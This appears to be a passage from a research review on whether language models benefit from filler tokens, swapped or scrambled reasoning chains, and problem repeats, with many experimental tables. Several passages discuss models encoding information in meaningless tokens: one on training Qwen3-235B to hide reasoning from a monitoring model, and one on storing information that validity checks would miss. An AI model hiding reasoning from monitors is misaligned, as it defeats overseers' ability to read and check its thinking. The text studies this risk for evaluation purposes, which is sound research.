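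Malformed and unfinished records may also contribute to the lead over correct records. Across the five test sets, about 31% of the records from the Searchformer model trained on correct records contained a formatting error, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped ones. Some records reached the length limit without producing a path. A model that has to keep its record consistent with the maze can make more kinds of mistakes when the maze is unfamiliar.

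### The answer-only comparison

The Searchformer half of the table has no model trained on paths alone. Its 95.4% result on Drunkard mazes therefore shows that training on swapped records beat training on correct ones, but not that it beat training without records.

This gap matters because swapped reasoning did not help in two other experiments that included the comparison. In one, Valmeekam and colleagues trained an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with records in plain English. In the other, reported in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem describes how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, then asks for a total. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a program can check each step of a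 solution. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows percent accuracy for each type of training.

| Model and test problems | Answer only | Swapped reasoning | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze model, Wilson | 10.0 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | 99.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, depth-first | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Drunkard | 61.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |
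| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| iGSM, 20 operations | 18.0 | 16.5 | 83.3 |

Qwen3-8B solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes before this training and 98.0% after training with swapped records. Training on the paths alone did slightly better, so the improvement did not depend on the swapped records. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes, and that the model only needed to learn the answer format. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but that holds only for the comparison with the untrained model, not for the comparison with training on the paths alone.

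On iGSM, swapped reasoning was again slightly worse than none. The models that wrote it solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, apparently without help from the text, but only 20% of those with 15 operations. On problems longer than those in training, they did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time because products with a zero in them are common. Correct reasoning raised accuracy by more than 65 points at 20 operations, so the content of the chain matters a great deal when a problem needs many dependent steps.

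The model trained on correct solutions sometimes gave a correct answer with an invalid solution. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. More than half of these invalid solutions had sound arithmetic and formatting but used the wrong quantities from the problem or named quantities that weren't in it.

Puduppully and colleagues also randomly reordered the tokens in the opening sentences of each training solution, leaving the rest intact. Scrambling a nominal 10% of the sentences did not reduce accuracy, even though the resulting models never wrote a valid solution. With 30% scrambled, accuracy at 20 operations was 43.5%, far above the 18.0% for answer-only training. The scrambled sentences still contain names and values from the real solution, so a text can carry useful information even when it fails every check of validity.

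Heavier scrambling had the opposite problem as a control, because accuracy fell too low. With 75% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 0.6%, far below what answer-only training or always answering zero achieved. On longer problems, most of these models never stopped generating text. Using their score as a baseline would greatly exaggerate the value of correct reasoning.

### Taking the text away again

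All these comparisons are between models with different training. The usual test of whether a model depends on its reasoning instead changes the text given to a single model, and training on filler affects that test too. Goyal and colleagues found that none of their models trained with pauses did as well as a standard model when the pauses were removed. Such a model has learned to answer after a delay, so removing the delay may itself hurt performance, as long runs of dots may have done in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues.

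Models trained on swapped reasoning at first learn to write text that is independent of the problem, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could lead them to store information about the problem in their choice of tokens. Levy and colleagues distinguish what tokens mean in English from what they carry for the model, which allows for this possibility. A program that checks whether a record is valid A* would not detect the stored information. Replacing the record with one that the same model wrote for another maze might reveal it, since the answers should get worse if the original record carries something specific to its own maze.

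Baherwani and colleagues found a simpler case while trying to train a model to hide its reasoning. They gave Qwen3-235B two math questions at once and had it write reasoning about each before answering both. They rewarded it for answering the second question correctly and reduced the reward if another model found material about the second question in the reasoning about the first. The trained model answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the full score, so the model needed some token in that position and was not using anything hidden in the reasoning.

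## Recent large models that answer better after meaningless tokens

Many newer large models answer better after filler tokens, without having been trained on filler. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported this in December 2025 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, after testing 21 models on math problems that they had to answer immediately. The small transformers that solved 3SUM with dots had first been trained on dots, and the commercial models of 2023 gained almost nothing from filler.

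### Counting to 300 before the answer

Greenblatt's prompt told the model to reply in the form "Answer: [ANSWER]", with only a number and no reasoning. The problem came next, followed by a line that began with "Filler:" and counted up from 1. The instructions said this line would give the model extra space to process the problem. Ten solved examples from the same set of problems came first, each laid out as an earlier question and reply. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to complete that line. The other models did not accept prefilling, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, which makes an immediate answer likely but does not guarantee it. The filler was part of the prompt, so no model could miscount it the way some had in Sachan's study.

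The problems came from two sets that Greenblatt made. One consists of 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers each, such as

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))

where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2034, and the longest run of operations that depend on one another has five steps. The other set holds 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and from Hungarian high-school contests. In one of them, police handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus in pairs, and the solver must count the ways to do it (there are 105).

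Greenblatt avoided the standard collections of competition problems because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of them correctly without reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. This suggests that the model had memorized many of the answers, in which case a reasoning-free baseline would mostly measure recall. On the new competition set, success fell as difficulty rose, as expected.

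The table shows the accuracy of Opus 4.5 in percent for different lengths of filler.

| Filler counts up to | No filler | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Arithmetic | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 | – |

Counting to 30 produced most of the gain. Greenblatt compared results on the same problems with and without filler, so that differences in difficulty between problems would not affect the comparison. If filler had no effect, a difference as large as the one on the competition set would occur by chance about 4 times in 10 million. With up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler provided only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did.

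The content of the filler hardly mattered for this model. It scored 51% on the competition problems after counting to 300, 50% after repeated dots, and 51% after 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text.

A reader of the post suggested that the instructions might explain the gain, since promising extra space to think could signal that the question deserved care. Greenblatt tested this on the same problems. When the prompt announced filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with neither filler nor announcement. When the prompt contained filler but did not announce it, accuracy was 50.4%, and when it called the numbers "distractor tokens", 51.1%. The gain therefore came from the tokens, not the announcement. The tokens could still contain some other cue, but numbers, dots and mock Latin would all have to share it.

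### Repeating the problem

Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. With five copies, Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% on the competition set, the same as with filler. With ten copies, it scored about 60% on arithmetic.

Repeated text has meaning, but it gives the model no new information. It may help for the same reason as the repeated numbers in 2SUM-Transform, which is that the model can process the start of the problem again after it has processed the question at the end.

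The next table compares several models. For competition problems, the filler is a count to 300 and the prompt has five copies of the problem. For arithmetic, the filler is a count to 100 and the prompt has ten copies. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Competition, plain | Filler | Copies | Arithmetic, plain | Filler | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
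| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
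| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

Greenblatt tested filler on 17 models, and nine showed no significant gain on either set: Qwen3-235B, three small Claude models called Haiku, and every OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. A model's age explains little of this. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, showed no significant gain, while Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, did better with repeated problems (21.9% against 19.2%).

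Greenblatt thinks ability matters more. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school student, then used the estimates to find the solving time at which each model succeeds half the time. Repeating the problem raised this time by a factor of about 1.3 for every model above a certain level of ability, but barely changed it for weaker models. The benefit of filler grew more gradually with ability and leveled off at about the same factor.

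Gemini 3 Pro does not fit this account. Filler lowered its arithmetic score by 21 points, although filler raised its score on the competition problems by seven points and repeating the problem raised its arithmetic score by 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 14 points from the same filler on the same arithmetic expressions. Adding a string of numbers after an expression full of numbers may have disrupted how the newer model read the problem or formatted its answer, but Greenblatt did not investigate this.

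Both problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helps with anything else. He at first described the result as a basic form of metacognition, because the model seems to decide what to compute at filler tokens, which don't specify any computation. He later said he should have chosen another word.

### Seventeen fillers

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported that the choice of filler mattered for most models. Their comparison was much larger than Greenblatt's brief one of counting, dots and mock Latin, which had suggested that any harmless text would work.

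Their three tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, and counting how many variables a short piece of code assigns a value to. Each task had 1,000 problems. Four-digit multiplication was suitably difficult because most models can multiply three-digit numbers without reasoning and none can reliably multiply five-digit ones. The experimenters prefilled the filler into the model's reply instead of adding it to the question, and adjusted each of the 17 filler sequences to about the same number of tokens. Any solved examples in the prompt contained the same filler. The baseline had no filler anywhere.

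The most surprising result came from multiplication with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Without examples in the prompt, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy, while some other fillers raised it. With five or ten examples, the fillers that had hurt most tended to help most, and those that had helped tended to hurt. In one set of runs, counting raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. In another, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered accuracy without examples, but all 17 raised it with two.

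Without examples, a string of digits after a multiplication problem may do harm because the model can't tell whether the digits belong to the problem. Ten examples in which the digits never matter would show the model that they don't. This would explain why the digits stop doing harm, but not why they become better than other fillers, and nobody has tested it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a filler's effect depends on the combination of its tokens and the preceding text.

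Many of these differences are small enough for chance to matter. In five runs with ten examples, random numbers improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The result can also depend on the measure used. In one run, the digits of pi lowered accuracy by half a point but raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.33.

The effect of filler also depended on the task. All 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with nested arithmetic, where it scored only about 11% without filler. Almost every filler helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, although random tokens helped only with arithmetic.

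### Thirteen models

For the comparison between models, Baherwani and colleagues used ten examples, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as the meaningless tokens. They left out the variable counting problems because most of the models solve nearly all of them anyway. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Counting | Multiplication, no filler | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
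| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
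| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

*These models did not accept prefilling.

The result for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic is close to Greenblatt's, even though the two studies used separately generated problems and different filler positions. Several open-weight models improved on multiplication but not on arithmetic, where their baseline scores were low.

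The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table and the least reliable. Some models reason first even when told to answer immediately. The experimenters discarded those answers, but models are more likely to reason about hard problems, so the remaining answers come mostly from easy ones. When Opus 4.6 had to write out the counting itself, it reasoned in about 90% of its replies and was right in about 91% of the others. Under the same conditions, Opus 4.5 reasoned in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. Prefilling "Answer:" stopped Opus 4.5 from reasoning, and its accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%. Opus 4.6 does not allow this correction, so it is unknown how much of its 30-point gain would remain.

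Fillers can also break the format of an answer. When the experimenters ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own computers, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler. The Fibonacci numbers and dots raised this score by about 1.5 points. Repeating the word "pause" lowered it by 79 points, and lists of animals, fruits or the NATO alphabet lowered it to zero. After those lists, the model wrote at great length instead of giving a short answer. Mixing the Fibonacci numbers with just 25% animal names was enough to cause this. A score of zero here means that the model gave no answer the experimenters could grade, so it doesn't measure whether the model can multiply without a chain.

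### Gains without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention in Qwen3-235B to test whether a gain comes from computation on the problem at the filler positions. In the strictest version, the filler positions could attend to one another but to nothing before them, so they received no information about the problem. The position that produced the answer could still attend directly to the question.

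Without examples, counting raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. With attention blocked, accuracy was 60.7%, so nearly all of the gain remained. In a related series of runs, blocking only the path from the filler to the question reduced a gain of about eight points by 0.9 points. Stopping the filler positions from attending to one another reduced a gain of nearly nine points by 2.7 points.

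Something other than work on the question must therefore have helped, perhaps the change in positions or in attention that any inserted text causes. The experiment does not identify which, and no single path explained the gain for all tasks and fillers.

The same model may well have calculated something on variable counting, where animal names helped a lot and the Fibonacci numbers only a little. The experimenters trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the internal values at the filler positions. At layer 75 of 94, it was right 70% of the time for animals and 55% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar classifier reached 56% when there was no filler. So information about the answer had collected at the animal positions, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

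Moving the filler is a simpler test, and it works on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Repeating it before the problem raised accuracy to only 73.4%, and doing so on arithmetic problems lowered accuracy slightly. This would be expected if the model calculates at the filler positions, since a position cannot attend to a problem that comes later. But putting the filler first also leaves the question right next to the answer, so the test does not rule out an effect of distance or attention.

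### Systems of equations

In the same month, Brauer and colleagues reported stronger evidence of calculation in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose problems with a known intermediate result so they could look for that result inside the model.

Their systems of equations use made-up variable names. In one example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the model has to give twice *cad* minus 29. It must calculate 100, 79, 158 and then 129, ignoring irrelevant variables. The other tasks combine facts, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, or giving the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. Each prompt had five examples with filler, and the filler followed the question. The table shows percent accuracy at filler lengths that worked well.

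| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | Filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter of an unstated name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, so the two models' results in the last row are not comparable. With filler, DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its accuracy on the equations, but Greenblatt had found no significant change for it on nested arithmetic. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence about whether filler helps the same model on another.

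Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters, accuracy on the first task leveled off about ten points lower, though still above the score without filler. Scrambling keeps the same tokens but makes their order unpredictable. The disorder probably distracts the model, and random text used as a control could do the same. Filler before the question did not improve results on any of these tasks.

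### Reading the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models represented at the dots. This method passes the internal values from a middle layer through the model's final output step to show which token they make most likely. If that token is "74" at a dot, this suggests that the model is representing the number 74 there.

When adding two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 represented the first number most clearly at the start of the filler, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

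For the equations, the experimenters looked for the value of the variable in the question (79 in the example above). They ranked the number tokens by how strongly the filler positions favored them overall. In problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, the right value was among the top two 82% of the time. It was among the top five 95% of the time. When they checked each problem against the readout from a different problem, that share fell to about 1%, so the readout was specific to the problem and not a list of common numbers.

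Dots help the model solve these equations even though, according to the theory in earlier sections, they should not help with problems that have to be solved in steps. The logit lens suggests that the model already goes through the whole sequence at the answer position without filler, with early values in earlier layers and later values in later ones. With filler, the same values appear in the same order of layers, but spread over many positions. The number of steps has not grown, but the extra positions may help the model find the right variables more reliably or carry out each step more accurately. In a written chain, by contrast, each value appears just before the model writes it down.

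### Transplanting the dots

A readable value need not affect the answer, so Brauer and colleagues moved the contents of the filler positions from one problem to another. A transformer's key-value cache stores the results from each position that later positions will need for attention. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on two problems with the same final arithmetic but different values of the queried variable. They then replaced the cached states at 100 dots in the second problem with those from the first, leaving the question and everything else unchanged.

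If the model used what was stored at the dots, its answer should move toward the first problem's answer. Across 409 such pairs, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of the pairs, and in 6.4% it became the first problem's answer.

The dots therefore influence the answer, and the direction of the change depends on the problem they came from. But complete swaps were rare, and most of the changed answers were wrong. That is understandable, because the original question was still in the model's input and conflicted with the dots. On the simpler task of adding a number to a fact, the answer swapped completely in 13% of pairs.

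A finer version used pairs of atomic-number sums that differed in only one element. The filler had 53 positions, and the logit lens had often found the first element's number at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the shift in ranking that the whole filler produced. Transplanting the other 41 moved the answer by only 12 places in the ranking and never swapped it. The positions where the number is readable are therefore also the ones that most affect the answer, so the readout is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

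These results come from different models and tasks than the blocked-attention results, so the two don't necessarily conflict. DeepSeek V3 uses its dots to solve equations, while counting can improve Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Accuracy improves in both cases, so an experimenter needs access to the model's internals to tell them apart. For Claude, Gemini and GPT models, only the companies that make them have that access.

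### Newer models

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and such training might have changed how a model uses filler. Brauer and colleagues therefore tested Kimi K2.5, a successor trained this way, and prefilled an empty reasoning section so that it would not write a chain. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations.

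They also had Kimi K2.5 write the filler itself, after showing it examples and telling it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71% of 1,300 attempts. In the attempts that did, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. Excluding the other attempts could have left a larger share of easy problems, as with Opus 4.6, but only 1% of all attempts contained written reasoning.

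In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judges that the model, like other recent Claude models, can benefit to a limited extent from a sequence such as "1 2 3" in place of its reasoning. The company considers the risk small because the hidden work must be "almost strictly parallel", without the step-by-step progress of ordinary reasoning. The experiments so far fit this, although the equations needed four dependent operations and still became much easier with filler. A single forward pass can carry out a short sequence of steps, and filler can make those steps more reliable.

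No published filler test seems to cover a model released since the middle of 2026, and the standard design is becoming harder to apply because it needs a model that will answer without reasoning. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 already do not allow prefilling. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, queried several Claude models in October 2026 and reports that reasoning could not be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5, although it could in the smaller Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the reasoning-free baseline or the effect of filler for a model like Opus 5.5.

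### Filler as a floor

A score with filler measures how well a model does without written reasoning, but the model may still reason internally. For Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, the choice of baseline makes a small difference. The chain adds 45.4 points over no filler (90.6 minus 45.2) and 39.6 over counting to 300. For DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations, filler raises the baseline by 30 points and so reduces the apparent gain from any chain by the same amount. As with 3SUM, a chain that did no better than dots here would not show that the model had answered without intermediate steps, since Brauer and colleagues found those steps at the dots.

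The floor set by a filler score can also be too low, as it may have been with the long strings of dots in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points lower on arithmetic when the filler was counting, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 90.6 to zero when it was a list of animals. In these cases the filler itself lowered the score, independently of the missing chain of thought. Comparing a filler score with the score for an immediate answer shows whether it is too high or too low to serve as the floor, which the filler score alone cannot show.

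Matching the filler's length to the chain's creates another problem for current models, whose chains can run to thousands of tokens. More filler stops helping long before that length. Claude Opus 4 solved 44.0% of the competition problems after counting to 300 and 40.6% after counting to 3,000. On arithmetic, GPT-4.1's score fell from 15.8% with no filler to 11.0% after counting to 1,000. Filler as long as a modern chain may therefore give a lower score than a short string of dots, and the experimenter would credit that difference to the chain.

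Leaving out the filler avoids these distortions but does not remove all reasoning either. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations with nothing between the question and the answer, and the logit lens showed the intermediate values forming layer by layer at the position where it answered.

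## Random tokens and random words in place of long reasoning chains

The chains in the 2023 experiments were a few sentences long. Models now often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and in May 2026 Chen and colleagues tested what happens when random text replaces such a long chain. They used three open-weight models: OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

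The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right. CodeElo consists of programming-contest problems that must be answered with a working program. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

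Each model first solved the problems normally, and the experimenters saved its reasoning chains. They then altered a chain, placed it after the question, and had the same model answer again. Chen and colleagues call this last step answer extraction and limit their claims to it. A model that can find the answer in scrambled reasoning might still have needed to write that reasoning in order when it first solved the problem.

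### Made to answer or free to write

With its stored reasoning chain removed, DeepSeek scored 46% on AIME in free generation, where it could write a new chain in its reply, and 0% in answer-only mode.

DeepSeek scored just under 90% with its intact chain. The chain's measured benefit is about 44 points if the free-generation score is the floor, and nearly 90 if the answer-only score is. The free-generation comparison measures how much the model loses when it has to start again. Measuring how much it loses when it can't write any reasoning requires the answer-only score.

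Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. The model reasons inside a marked thinking block before writing out a solution. Their method, NoThinking, fills the block with one dummy sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", closes it, and lets the model continue.

On two collections of formal theorem-proving problems, NoThinking was about as accurate as normal thinking while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics and coding, it was less accurate when the model had one attempt, but it caught up when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right.

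The model still reasoned after the dummy sentence. In one printed example, the problem is to find xy, given that log_x(y^x) and log_y(x^(4y)) both equal 10. The normal run used 6,099 tokens. It reached the right answer, 25, fairly early, then rechecked it by searching for x and y numerically, and arrived at 25 again. After closing its thinking block, it repeated the derivation in its response. The NoThinking run used 373 tokens, which is still enough for a worked solution. Filling the thinking block therefore removed the search and the checking, but the model could still write out the derivation.

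NoThinking barely reduced the number of tokens on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why it had no advantage over ordinary thinking there, even when they limited both methods to a similar length. The model may have written outside the thinking block much of what it would otherwise have written inside it.

The most quoted comparison in "Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking" uses answer-only mode, but only for some runs. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. When a run reached the token limit, the experimenters closed the thinking block if it was still open and added "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer at once. They set the limit for normal thinking slightly below the average length of the NoThinking runs. Many of the normal runs would have been in the middle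 of a long search at that point, while many of the NoThinking runs had finished. The result shows that a short, complete solution gives better accuracy than the beginning of a long one, which is useful to someone paying for tokens. It does not measure the accuracy of a model that writes no reasoning.

### Models that go on reasoning

Later work found the same problem with other ways of switching reasoning off. *AdaptThink* (2025) leaves out the dummy sentence and makes the model close its thinking block immediately. It reports that thinking brings notable benefits only on difficult problems, but the model still writes a solution after closing the block. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes three ways reasoning models respond to an instruction to skip thinking. Some answer directly, some start thinking again and write a second marker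 to end it, and some start thinking again without writing a marker. A program that looks only for markers would count the last group as having skipped thinking.

Some developers build a switch into the model that turns thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off, and another model judged that 92 to 100% of the replies contained reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, these replies still averaged between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 11,000 for the 4B and 14B models with thinking on. On MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, replies with thinking off averaged about 900 to 1,000 tokens.

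*Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that visible reasoning persists even under strict controls. It was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions, and most common on open questions. Models that gave only an answer tended to lose accuracy on open questions, while accuracy on the other two types stayed fairly stable. A reasoning-free baseline is therefore least reliable on open problems like those in AIME, where the chain should matter most.

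Free generation causes a similar difficulty when random text replaces the chain. A model may recognize the text as useless, ignore it and solve the problem in its reply. Its score would then measure how well it recovers, and two kinds of random text could give the same score even if the model had found useful information in one of them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with a related case, in which a model reads a corrupted chain but still gives the right final answer. To test whether the model was solving the problem afresh, the experimenters removed the question, leaving only the corrupted chain. In another version, they made the answer begin by referring back to the reasoning. The model still often corrected the error, especially if it was large, so starting again from the question cannot be the whole explanation.

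Chen and colleagues also removed the question. Given only its intact chain, GPT-OSS scored 89.3% on AIME, two points lower than when it also had the question. In answer-only mode, the model was evidently reading the answer from the chain or working it out from the chain's contents, and had little need for the question.

For a fair comparison, the model has to answer again from its intact chain by the same procedure it uses with the altered chains. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of reasoning about code, explains why. When an experimenter shortens a stored chain, the model has to write a new answer, and that alone can change whether the answer is correct. Comparing the new answer with the one from the original run mixes the effect of shortening the chain with the effect of answering again. Chen and colleagues have the model answer again from the intact chain, and all their figures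 below are for answer-only mode.

### The scores on AIME

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, among the three models. Each shuffled condition randomizes the order of tokens, words or lines across the whole chain.

| Text before the answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 78.0 | 91.3 |
| No chain | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 2.7 |
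| Shuffled tokens | 1.3 | 16.3 |
| Shuffled words | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled lines | 78.0 | 90.9 |

Every model scored well with the intact chain and badly without it. Scores with random text were much closer to those with no chain than to those with the intact chain. Shuffling the lines made almost no difference. Shuffling the words lowered OLMo's score from 78.0% to 77.7% and left DeepSeek's at 89.7%, but it lowered GPT-OSS's from 91.3% to 62.2%.

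Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can extract an answer from a chain almost regardless of word order, as long as the words stay whole. A model that copied an answer already written in the chain would behave the same way, and when they masked every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS lost 18 points.

If a program splits text at spaces, a "word" in a mathematical chain can be a whole expression. A chain that Chen and colleagues print contains "9\*21+7" and "21+49", both without spaces. Shuffling words keeps the numbers in these expressions next to the right operators, while shuffling tokens breaks the expressions apart. The large gap between the two kinds of shuffling may reflect short calculations that survived, and not only the meanings of individual words.

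### Floors that disagree

The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear-cut. The next table omits OLMo on CodeElo, whose results need separate discussion, and adds a milder kind of shuffling that reorders the words within each line but keeps the lines in order.

| Text before the answer | GPT-OSS, CodeElo | DeepSeek, CodeElo | OLMo, GPQA | GPT-OSS, GPQA | DeepSeek, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
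| Random words | 21.3 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 47.5 |
| Shuffled tokens | 27.5 | 20.8 | 26.8 | 44.4 | 56.1 |
| Shuffled words | 31.1 | 27.2 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Words shuffled within lines | 36.0 | 65.7 | 54.5 | 69.7 | 78.8 |
| Shuffled lines | 43.4 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

DeepSeek solved none of the CodeElo problems with the reasoning chain removed, 17.9% with random tokens in its place, and 20.6% with random words. With the chain's tokens shuffled, it solved 20.8%. The shuffled tokens seem to have preserved a fair amount of useful information when compared with removing the chain, but they preserved essentially none when compared with random words.

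DeepSeek's score of zero without a chain is strange, because OLMo has about a twentieth as many parameters and solved 7.6% of the problems without one. DeepSeek can evidently write some correct programs without help from its reasoning, since it did so after random tokens, which contain no information about the problem. A likely explanation is that the prompt without a chain led it to write something the grader could not run, such as a description or an incomplete program. If so, the score without a chain is too low a baseline, and the random tokens helped only by leading the model to write programs the grader could run.

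Answer-only mode is also less strict for code than for mathematics, because an AIME answer takes one or a few tokens, but a program can take hundreds. The model can build on each line as it writes the next, and it can even reason in the comments. A model that solves a CodeElo problem after random text, without a reasoning chain, could still have reasoned while writing the program.

On GPQA, OLMo's floors differ in the opposite direction. It answered 35.9% of the questions correctly (71) with no chain and 22.2% (44) after random words. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, with a standard error of 6. So OLMo knew or could work out some answers from the question alone. The random words removed the reasoning and also stopped the model from using the question, which brought its accuracy down to chance.

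OLMo scored lower with random words in place of its chain than with the chain removed, so the random-word score understates what OLMo can do without its chain. With the chain's words shuffled, OLMo scored 48.0%, which is 12.1 points above its score with the chain removed and 25.8 points above its score with random words. More than half of the 25.8-point gap comes from the damage the random words did.

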